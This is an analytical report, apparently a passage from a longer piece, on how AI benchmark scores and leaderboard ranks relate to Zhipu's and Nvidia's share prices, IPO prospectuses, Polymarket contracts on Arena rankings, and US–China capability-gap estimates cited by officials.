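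| Date in 2026 | Zhipu's shares | News about models | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | closed up 29% | Zhipu released GLM-5 | a new product to sell, growing demand, few shares free to trade |
| 15 June | up 32.8% | Zhipu released GLM-5.2 | a US order suspending top American models overseas, a rebound after a steep fall |
| 22 June | market value passed HK$1 trillion | GLM-5.2 ranked second on a coding leaderboard | the leading American model still missing, a week of rising prices |
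| 17 July | closed down 28.5% | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked near the top | a market-wide slump, new shares, early investors free to sell |
| 24 November | up 15%, then down 3% by late morning | Zhipu had released GLM-5.4 the evening before | a surge in American shares overnight |

In February, investors were reacting partly to claims that CNBC could not verify, from a comparison in which Zhipu chose the rivals. Their reaction may still have been reasonable. Zhipu raised the price of access to its models by about 83% over the first quarter, and use still grew about 400% from a year earlier. Investors may have seen GLM-5 as a reason to expect more such growth. The small supply of shares could also have added to the jump, because Zhipu's early investors had agreed not to sell until July. Investors who wanted to own a company that only develops AI models also had very few to choose from.

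The June rise followed a steep fall. Zhipu's shares had touched HK$1,993 on 29 May, but in the two weeks to 12 June they and those of its Chinese rival MiniMax nearly halved, according to 财新网's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026). A share that falls from 100 to 50 and then gains 32.8% is at about 66, so this jump would have recovered only about a third of the loss. On 15 June the shares rose as much as 48% before giving back part of the gain.

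The American order gave investors a reason to buy that did not depend on a benchmark score. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, linked the rally to the gap left by the shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But the score probably helped too, because foreign customers who had lost access to the best American models would hardly have considered GLM-5.2 as a replacement if it had been far behind.

On 22 June, Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that GLM-5.2 ranked second on Code Arena's list for building websites, behind Fable 5. The same reasoning applies here, since GLM-5.2 was in effect first for customers who could not use Fable 5.

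Of the dates in the table, 22 June comes closest to isolating the ranking's effect on the share price, because investors already knew about the product, which Zhipu had launched a week earlier. But the shares had been climbing steeply since 15 June, and some investors had probably seen the ranking before it appeared in the news. The price peaked at HK$2,980 on 22 June, more than 25 times the initial offering price of HK$116.20. Zhipu's market value of HK$1 trillion was about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue. Even the top position on a coding leaderboard could justify that valuation only with very optimistic assumptions about future sales.

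### When a rival did well

Zhipu's competitor Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to a Goldman Sachs report cited by 杨 in *314亿配售后七天浮亏44%*, the model joined the world's best on Arena's coding ranking and the Artificial Analysis index. On 17 July Zhipu's shares fell from HK$1,548 to HK$1,107, and shares in MiniMax, another competitor of Moonshot, fell 16%. Zhipu fell another 19.6% the next trading day and closed at HK$890.50.

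If a good ranking for GLM-5.2 helped Zhipu in June, a good ranking for K3 could have hurt it in July. Investors who sold were more likely worried about quality than about K3 starting a price war, since K3 was the most expensive Chinese model yet. Zhipu's lead would be worth little to them if a competitor could erase it within a month.

Other causes would have pushed Zhipu's share price down even without K3. The main Hong Kong and mainland indexes hit new lows that day, and shares linked to AI computing and chips led the decline. Investors who held 5.83% of Zhipu had been free to sell since 7 July. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, put the shares about to reach the market at US$11.5 billion, as a record wave of lock-ups ended. Zhipu had also just completed the HK$31.4 billion share sale that Cao (2026) described in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI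 and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*. The price had already fallen 46% from its peak by 7 July, more than a week before K3, so K3 may have sped up the decline but did not start it.

### Where Zhipu's shares stand now

Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on the evening of 23 November, after the Hong Kong market had closed, and said it matched models four times its size. The next morning the shares rose as much as 15%. By 11:17 they were down 3.17% at HK$329.40, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026). The early rise may have had little to do with the model, since American shares had surged overnight and Nvidia had gained 31% after Jensen Huang returned as its chief executive.

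A 15% move was also not unusual for Zhipu by then. 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026) reported that the shares fell 10% on the morning of 20 November. They were down more than 11% at one point on 25 November, up more than 12% on the 26th and up more than 20% on the 27th, according to headlines listed with 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%*. The shares moved by 10% or more on five of six trading days, and only one of those five came straight after a launch. The jump on 24 November was ordinary for that week, so it is weak evidence that investors were reacting to GLM-5.4.

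At HK$329.40, Zhipu's shares were 89% below their June peak but still worth 2.8 times their issue price. The company, which now calls itself Z.AI, had about 488 million shares at the end of November, according to its *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), so it was worth about HK$161 billion at that price. The shares have continued to swing since. On 4 December, eleven days after Zhipu's latest flagship release, they were up 20% just after 10 a.m., according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), but kept only about a tenth of that gain by the close.

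Customers kept using Zhipu's models while its shares were falling. In early November its GLM models accounted for more than 60% of the tokens that users of Databricks, a data and AI platform, ran through open-weight models. The fall in the share price is therefore weak evidence about whether the models got better or worse. In June investors had bought the shares expecting Zhipu to have few competitors and American companies to be absent from much of the market. By the autumn they were paying much less for that prospect.

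### DeepSeek and Nvidia

The best-known market reaction to an AI model came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost a record $589 billion in market value. Commentators blamed R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released on 20 January.

R1 scored close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, but the threat to Nvidia's shareholders came from DeepSeek's claim that its training costs were far below what American companies were thought to spend. If others could copy the method, they might need fewer chips for the same result. Strong scores alone might well have pushed Nvidia's shares up, because better models usually mean more customers for AI and more demand for chips. The scores still mattered, since a cheap model that performed badly would have been no reason to buy fewer chips.

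Four American trading days passed between R1's release and the fall in share prices on 27 January, and DeepSeek had published its low training costs a month before the release, with its earlier model, V3. If investors had been responding directly to the scores or the costs, most of the fall should have come sooner. The main change by 27 January was probably that more people were paying attention. An event study that looked only at the day of R1's release and the day after would have missed one of the largest falls in stock market history. Björkegren mentions this delay when he explains why he reports results for every day of his window.

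The fall does not seem to fit a general pattern. Björkegren also found that in 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones. When he added the 2025 releases, which include R1, the difference turned slightly positive for Google and Amazon and shrank to roughly zero for the S&P 500. Most of these results were not statistically significant.

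### Separating the score from the launch

So far, there is little evidence that a high score moves markets by itself. The only direct test, Björkegren's split by Arena score, found no effect, though in a market where a company's rank should matter least. For Zhipu and DeepSeek, good scores seem to have mattered in combination with other circumstances. GLM-5.2 was good enough to replace models that customers could no longer get, and R1 was good enough to make DeepSeek's low costs alarming. A model with the same scores might have moved prices very little if its rivals had been available and its costs had been normal.

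A better test would start from what investors expected. A share price already reflects the score that investors think a company will get, so it should respond only to the difference. If they expect a new model to score 60% and it scores 55%, the company's shares may fall even though 55% is a record. A researcher could estimate:

abnormal return = a + b × (score − expected score) + c × price change + d × new products + error

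The number b is the effect of the score with the rest of the launch held fixed. Forecasters already predict results on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, so expected scores are available for some tests. Björkegren's comparison of each model with the leading score of the day partly accounts for expectations, but a model can come close to the leader and still disappoint people who expected it to win.

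Scores published after a launch would also help. METR's estimates usually appear some time after a launch, and leaderboards such as Code Arena add results once enough people have voted. Investors already know about the product and its price by then, so a sudden move in the shares would be easier to attribute to the score. Corrections to published scores could serve the same purpose, as could comparing launches where a company published its results some days before customers could use the product.

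Even a well-designed study of a single company would take a long time to give an answer. Suppose that Zhipu's daily share returns ordinarily have a standard deviation of about 10%, and that a surprisingly good score adds 5 percentage points. A researcher would need about 16 launches with good surprises to distinguish that effect from chance at the usual 95% level, because the margin of error on an average of 16 such days is about 4.9 points. An effect of 2 points would require nearly 100 launches. Zhipu released at least four flagship models in 2026, and they can't all have been good surprises. A study would have to pool many listed developers to find an effect of this size, and there were hardly enough of them to try before Anthropic went public.

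## Leaderboard ranks in fundraising, share offerings and prediction markets

A company selling shares to the public has to set out its case in a prospectus, and some AI companies have included benchmark results in theirs. These results are one argument among many, and their effect on buyers mostly has to be inferred, because investors rarely say which part of a launch persuaded them to buy shares. Ranks also directly determine payouts in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on which company leads Arena.

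### Zhipu's case to investors

Zhipu listed in January 2026 under Chapter 18C of Hong Kong's listing rules, which admits specialist technology companies that cannot meet the exchange's usual financial tests. In the first half of 2025 it had revenue of 191 million yuan and spent 1,595 million on research, so it had no profits to show investors and presented several rankings instead.

| Zhipu's claim | Where the ranking came from | Date |
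|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 third in the world across twelve benchmarks | Zhipu's evaluation, credited to a consultant | July 2025 |
| GLM-4.5 fifth on Chatbot Arena and WebDev Arena | visitors' votes | September 2025 |
| GLM-4.5 second-lowest hallucination rate in the world | a public hallucination leaderboard | September 2025 |
| GLM-4.6 first in the world on Code Arena | visitors' votes | November 2025 |

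Zhipu credited the twelve-benchmark result to its industry consultant, Frost & Sullivan, but wrote in a footnote that these were the tests "we used to evaluate GLM-4.5", so the score appears to be self-reported.

The footnote also gives enough numbers to show how the ranking worked.

| Type of test | Number of tests | GLM-4.5 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 3 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| Reasoning | 7 | 68.8 | 74.2 |
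| Coding | 2 | 50.9 | 55.5 |
| All twelve | 12 | 63.2 | 65.0 |

The overall figure is a plain average of the twelve tests: (3 × 58.1 + 7 × 68.8 + 2 × 50.9) / 12 = 63.1, which matches the reported score apart from rounding. Seven of the twelve tests measure reasoning, so reasoning carries 58% of the weight. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 ranked third in the world and was only 1.8 points behind the leader overall, although it trailed the best rival by 3 to 5.4 points on every type of test. Different rivals must have led different types, because a single rival that led all three would have been about 4.7 points ahead overall. Third place is a respectable result for a small company, but a customer who wanted a coding model would have cared more about the 4.6-point gap in coding.

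Zhipu's summary ranked GLM-4.6 first outright on Code Arena. A report on the prospectus, carried by the trading platform Webull, made the weaker claim that the model was tied for first with the world's top models.

Zhipu's summary lists twelve major risks, none of which concerns benchmarks or rankings. The closest is that its commercial success depends on how well its models perform. At the front of the final prospectus, Zhipu AI (2025) gives a more useful warning that shares in specialist technology companies carry a risk of "inflated valuation due to the difficulty in valuing such companies". This warning applies to every company that lists by the same route.

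The rankings also had little to do with how Zhipu made its money. Installing models on customers' own computers brought in about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, and installations in mainland China alone made up three quarters of total revenue. A Chinese bank or ministry choosing a supplier for such a project has to consider things that Code Arena's voters don't, such as who will maintain the system. The ranks were better evidence for the business Zhipu hoped to build, selling access to its models over the internet, which then brought in only 15% of revenue.

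### What the buyers said

Caixin Global (2026) reported that retail investors oversubscribed Zhipu's share offering 1,159 times and that the company was worth HK$55.5 billion ($7.1 billion) at its debut, roughly 165 times its 2024 revenue. Zhipu had initially set aside 5% of the shares, worth about HK$217 million, for the Hong Kong public, so retail orders came to roughly HK$250 billion. Nobody recorded why these investors applied. Retail investors often ask for far more shares in a popular offering than they expect to receive, so the oversubscription is better evidence of enthusiasm for the listing than of interest in any particular fact in the prospectus.

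The people who did give reasons mostly talked about money. Xu's *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions* quoted Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, calling the listing a test of whether the company's technology could succeed commercially. Liu expected low prices to win users abroad, and Zhipu's coding assistant cost about $3 a month. Analysts at HSBC cited the revenue growth of Zhipu and MiniMax. A high rank may still have mattered, because a cheap coding assistant appeals to foreign programmers only if it is good enough, but that is an inference.

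MiniMax raised about HK$4.8 billion in the same month, according to *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised it. One broker's later research shows how a rank can contribute to a share valuation. When the broker began covering MiniMax in June 2026, it counted the company's top-15 places in Artificial Analysis' text, video and speech tests among its competitive strengths. It then valued the shares at 80 times expected 2026 revenue and forecast that revenue would grow 181% a year to 2028, reaching 22 times its 2025 level.

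In this method the rank affects the valuation only by making fast growth more believable. If a drop down the rankings led the broker to expect growth of 150% in 2026 instead of 181%, its valuation would fall by 11%. Analysts cannot look up the right size for that adjustment, so two who agreed about the rank could still disagree widely about the price. KGI (2026), another broker, warned in a July briefing on Zhipu that the valuation might be "materially detached from actual earnings capacity".

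Since listing, Zhipu has also used the stock exchange to publicize its models. In June it issued a voluntary announcement, *Launch of GLM-5.2*, under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The announcement carries the exchange's standard notice that the exchange takes no responsibility for the contents or their accuracy, so publication through the exchange doesn't mean the exchange has checked it.

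### SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026), cites GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of science questions that experts wrote and checked, as evidence of the quality of xAI's Grok models. SpaceX tells investors that Grok reached "frontier-level performance in scientific reasoning" within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers had reported. The prospectus summary makes this claim twice without giving the score.

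Measuring speed flatters Grok. GPQA came out in November 2023, the same month as Grok-1. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it could not have published a GPQA score within two years of that release, however good the model was. A latecomer can also learn from methods its rivals have already worked out. Even if the claim is accurate, it does little to show whether Grok is better than GPT or Claude. SpaceX's prospectus names 41 outside sources for its industry data, which ranges from satellite counts to the rental price of chips, but none of those sources tests AI models.

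Keith Snyder, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, estimated that xAI accounted for 71% of SpaceX's valuation, according to Fortune (2026). Applied to the $1.77 trillion at which SpaceX went public, that is about $1.26 trillion, or nearly 400 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion, which includes the social network X. Snyder could not reach SpaceX's market value even by assuming "almost comical growth for AI", and hoped that most investors had ignored the company's projections. A GPQA score could not show whether the business would grow that much. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, thinks xAI's prospects depend less on any one benchmark win than on whether the wider group can keep paying for new models.

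Anthropic had much more revenue to show when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on 26 October. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) read the filing as a description of the company's products and found few concrete figures about them. One was that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. This is closer to what a buyer cares about than a test score, but it compares Claude only with Anthropic's own previous model, not with its rivals. The risks Rijo picked out were made-up answers, changing limits on use, and the retirement of models that customers had built their work around. A launch table could cover made-up answers, but it has no row for the other two risks.

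Anthropic reported $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026, while Zhipu had 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025. Leaderboard ranks plausibly carry more weight in a prospectus when a company has few sales to report, though two companies are too few to establish that. Neither the US Securities and Exchange Commission nor the Hong Kong exchange vouches for claims about ranks. The cover of Anthropic's filing states that the Commission has not passed judgment on the filing's accuracy.

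Prediction markets marked Anthropic down by only about 4% when its growth turned out to have slowed in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) guessed that traders already knew Anthropic had been through a rough patch in "relative practical model quality", since users had disliked several Opus models and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. By quality, he meant users' experience. Claude Fable 5.1 had ranked first on Artificial Analysis' top two indices in September, so if he is right, ranking first did not protect Anthropic from this judgment.

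### Private valuations

Evidence about private companies is even thinner. They sell shares to a few investors, usually without a public prospectus, and those investors seldom publish their reasoning. Analysts' methods give some idea of what matters to investors. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, gave Anthropic a score of 8.2 out of 10 in June, before the company went public.

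| Part of PitchBook's score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% |
| Capital efficiency | 20% |
| Governance optionality | 20% |
| Durability of its lead over competitors | 20% |
| Compute independence | 15% |

None of the parts of PitchBook's score is a benchmark rank. Anthropic's highest score was 9.2, for revenue quality, partly because PitchBook estimated that existing customers were spending 40% more each year. Benchmark rank could still affect the part about competitors. If a fall in the rankings took two points off that part, Anthropic's total would drop by 0.4, to 7.8. PitchBook expected the total to be between 7.5 and 8.8 once Anthropic published its accounts, so its uncertainty about the finances was larger than the effect of a severe loss of rank.

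A funding round that follows a record score is weak evidence that the score raised the share price. Companies choose when to raise money, and they tend to do it when they have several kinds of good news. Researchers also cannot run the event studies they use for listed shares, because a private company may set a new share price only once or twice a year.

Investors have also invested in the companies that evaluate models. Arena has raised venture capital from firms including a16z, whose survey of technology chiefs described leaderboards such as Arena as a key filter in choosing models. The value of these investments therefore depends partly on the attention that buyers and the press give the ranking.

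### Betting on first place

On Polymarket, a site for trading contracts on future events, a share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event. A trader who buys 1,000 shares at 11 cents pays $110 and receives $1,000 if the event happens.

Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays out on the company in first place on Arena's text leaderboard. If companies tie for first place, the one with the higher Arena score wins, and if their scores are also identical, the one whose name comes first alphabetically wins. Although the contract's title refers to the "best" model, traders are betting on which one Arena's visitors prefer.

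Details of the rules can change who wins. A similar contract, listed by the finance app Accrue, specifies Arena's default setting, "style control on", which adjusts ratings for features such as the length and formatting of answers. A model that wins votes with long, neatly formatted answers might lead only with the setting off.

Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by June 30?* had a looser rule, paying out if a company held the top Arena score "for any amount of time" before the deadline. This rewards lucky measurements. Suppose a new model is really 5 points worse than the leader, and the margins of error are ±10 points for the new model and ±5 for the leader, as they were for Google's two top models in November. The new model then has about a one-in-five chance of appearing ahead when its score first comes out, and it gets more chances as votes arrive. A contract settled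 at noon on one day gives it only one chance.

The sums traded are small compared with a share offering. Traders had exchanged about $1.56 million on the June contract when the odds were 11% for OpenAI and 6% for xAI. More than a third of that money was traded on xAI, so heavy trading did not mean high confidence. According to Polymarket, the end-of-2025 contract on the French developer Mistral drew $447,000 from 531 traders, or about $840 each.

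Even so, anyone holding such a contract has a reason to influence Arena's votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led Argon by 4 points in mid-November on 4,273 votes. Under the Elo formula, about 50 extra votes for a model with 4,273 would raise its rating by roughly 4 points. Voting is blind, so a cheat would have to wait for Arena to draw the model and recognize it from its answers. If it appeared in one contest in 50, collecting 50 votes would take about 2,500 contests, which might be easy to spot. A trader who had bought 10,000 shares at 20 cents would make $8,000 if the bet won, or about $3 a contest. That is little for someone voting by hand but might be enough for someone using software. This shows only that a motive exists, and a developer has a much stronger one, because a high rank can bring in customers.

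The contracts could also help researchers who study share prices estimate what investors expected before a launch. The price of a company's contract the day before a release is a public estimate of its chance of taking first place. But some contracts have only a few hundred traders, so one large order could move that estimate as much as real news about the model.

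## What benchmark comparisons do to government policy

Governments use benchmarks mainly to compare countries, and the best-known comparison is between American and Chinese models. The size of the gap depends heavily on who measures it and how. In spring 2026, tests put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro either two or eight months behind the leading American models, depending on which tests were used. American officials have cited such figures to support quite different policies, and there is little public evidence that a score changed which policies they wanted.

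### Gaps in percent

The most quoted figure is based on Arena scores and comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, scored 1,464. The Next Web (2026) reported this 39-point difference as a gap of 2.7%, relative to the Chinese model's score.

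That percentage means little, because Arena scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing Arena's predictions about votes. The share of votes is easier to interpret. Under the Arena formula, a model with a 39-point lead wins about 56% of votes. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, a gap large enough for GPT-4 to win at least 85% of votes. Chinese models caught up a great deal in those three years, at least as judged by Arena's voters.

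The Next Web also compared the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points "across major benchmarks" in May 2023. The 2023 figures seem to be differences between test scores, so dividing them by 2.7 doesn't show how much the gap shrank. In the same Stanford chapter, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

Bloomberg Intelligence, citing the LiveBench ranking, put the US lead in AI at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the lead at around 3%, also "the lowest on record".

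### CAISI's gap in months

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, measures the gap as a length of time. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), it used a method close to the one Ho and colleagues used to put many benchmarks on one scale, but it worked from single tasks and used the same slope for all of them. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and scored each model's capability in points, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

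CAISI converts a gap in points into months by finding an American model of about the same capability and counting the time since its release. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had been out for eight months.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
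| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing code) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 scored within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the first three tests but at least 33 points behind on the last three, which DeepSeek's technical report left out. On the benchmarks in the report, V4 looked level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

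Eight months is the better estimate of the two because CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and two of the tests are hard to train for. CAISI has not published PortBench, its own test, and the ARC Prize Foundation has shown the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in this set to few outsiders, if any. But the estimate depends on how CAISI weights the tests. Hacking and abstract puzzles each count for a fifth, which suits a government worried about cyberattacks better than a company that wants a cheap assistant. CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American AI, and outsiders cannot rerun a private test.

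In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put Zhipu's new model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. That lag was two months shorter than the one measured in April, but some of the gain may come from the change in tests, because the July set left out abstract reasoning, one of the fields where DeepSeek had done badly. Zhipu had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. On PortBench it scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61%.

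Estimates of hacking ability agree more closely. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The UK AI Security Institute, using its own 70 tests, also placed GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. The institute estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

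### Epoch AI's gap in months

Epoch AI measures the gap between Chinese and American models for every day instead of once per model. It takes the best Chinese score on its composite index that day and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

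Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, shows how sensitive the estimated gap is to the choice of margin. It scored 145.3, about 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025. That is just outside the one-point margin for counting the two as equal, so judged by Qwen3-Max, China was eight and a half months behind on 31 December. A two-point margin would have made the gap shorter. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Qwen3-Max, 139.8 to 153.2, is far wider than either margin.

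The daily count also grows by one each day until a better Chinese model appears. It will therefore be larger the week before such a launch than the week after, even if neither country has changed pace.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, while CAISI found an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 that spring. The two figures cover much the same group, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. They differ because the two organizations used different tests and weighted them differently, and because Epoch AI averaged several models while CAISI evaluated one. An official could honestly cite either figure.

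### How a new index moved the gap from 3 points to 12

The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. On version 5, which replaced it on 27 October 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Artificial Analysis removed the tests GDPval-AA (professional work), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents). It added FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the AI's change, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 research tasks. It replaced or revised three other tests and kept four.

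The published scores and weights are enough to work out where most of the 12 points come from.

| Test | Change | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | new | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | revised | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | new | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2 (research physics) | revised | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

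These four tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points. On the other five tests, which make up half the index, Kimi scored nearly the same as Opus overall.

Removing easy questions from a benchmark almost automatically widens the gap between models' scores. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 of CritPt's 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Suppose one model solves 54 of the 70 and another solves 48, and both solve the 30 easy ones. They score 77% and 69%, a gap of about 9 points. Without the easy problems, they score 24 and 18 out of 40, or 60% and 45%, and the gap grows to 15 points, although neither model has changed.

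The new figure may still be more accurate, since easy questions hide differences between strong models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) had warned in August against measuring all models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its time. But figures from different tests are not directly comparable, and a reader who saw 3 points in early October and 12 at the end of the month might have thought that Chinese developers had fallen back.

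Counting only models with released weights more than doubled the gap again, because Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's. The best models that anyone could download that day were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, both at 32, which is 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) based its headline on Artificial Analysis' other new scale, the Progress Index, on which Kimi had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. Kimi was therefore about three months behind on one of the firm's scales and about 12 points behind on the other, and a speechwriter could cite either figure to support the speech's argument.

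### Officials who cite the gap

American officials have cited both large and small gaps. On 1 October 2025, after CAISI had published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "DeepSeek lags far behind, especially in cyber and software engineering" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, 2025). He concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Low scores are a reason to choose another model, but they don't make a model dangerous. CAISI's separate security findings better supported the claim of danger. The evaluation covered older DeepSeek models and not V3.2, which was new at the time.

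CAISI (2025) reported in November that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet but still trailed the American leaders. By the following spring, people usually assumed such a lag. Policymakers took comfort in estimates that it was six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, upset that assumption. A day later David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, wrote "This is concerning" and noted that a Chinese model had topped Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) for the first time. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks blamed American bans on new data centers and the push for federal approval of model releases, which he called "how you lose the AI race."

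Arena's coding ranking is a narrow basis for that conclusion, though Sacks added that K3 was close to the frontier on other benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted K3's wins on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 well below the American leaders at hacking. Meanwhile, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and the headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

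Sacks had argued for light regulation for years, and Axios points out that he prescribed the same thing after K3, so the ranking probably didn't change his opinion. It did give him a new argument at a useful time, five weeks after Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

Other people used the gap to argue for other policies:

- Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese models were several months or more behind on a wide range of benchmarks, and that US export controls on chips were among the things holding Chinese labs back.
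- Senator Tom Cotton urged Lutnick in July to enforce strict export controls. Part of his case was that American companies were adopting Chinese models, which might contain hidden backdoors.
- Representative Ro Khanna, in a letter to Lutnick in August, Khanna (2026), wrote that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind". He wanted CAISI to have a permanent director and to resume publishing its tests for Chinese propaganda. The letter gives no source for the range.
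- The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited a gap of three to 12 months and scores on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, according to a Chinese summary of its *Red Lines* study on the site Huxiu. It wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release.

Almost any benchmark gap between American and Chinese models can support export controls. If Chinese models are far behind, the controls seem to be working, and if they are close, the controls seem to need tightening. The gap therefore does little to settle the argument, because officials can keep their positions as it changes.

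Scores probably have more influence on which models officials pay attention to. In July, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*, White House officials accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model, in this case Anthropic's. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, suggested that Moonshot had also got around the chip controls, and the Commerce Department was investigating. These accusations don't depend on a benchmark, but the White House would hardly have made them within a week of the launch if K3 had been mediocre. An opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026), reported that officials and lawmakers were also discussing proposals to ban or restrict open-weight models, and presented K3 as the reason for the renewed interest.

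Government policy also shapes which evaluations get done. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, according to Khanna's letter. The government had already decided that Chinese models were a threat before these evaluations were done. CNAS (2026) later drew on five such CAISI reports when it argued for more action, so a policy can produce the evidence that people then cite for extending it.

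To show that a score caused a policy, a researcher would need to find an official who changed position after a result, or a rule that takes effect at a certain score. Anthropic's proposal would have been such a rule, but it depended on whether a model passed a safety test, not on how the model compared with a rival.

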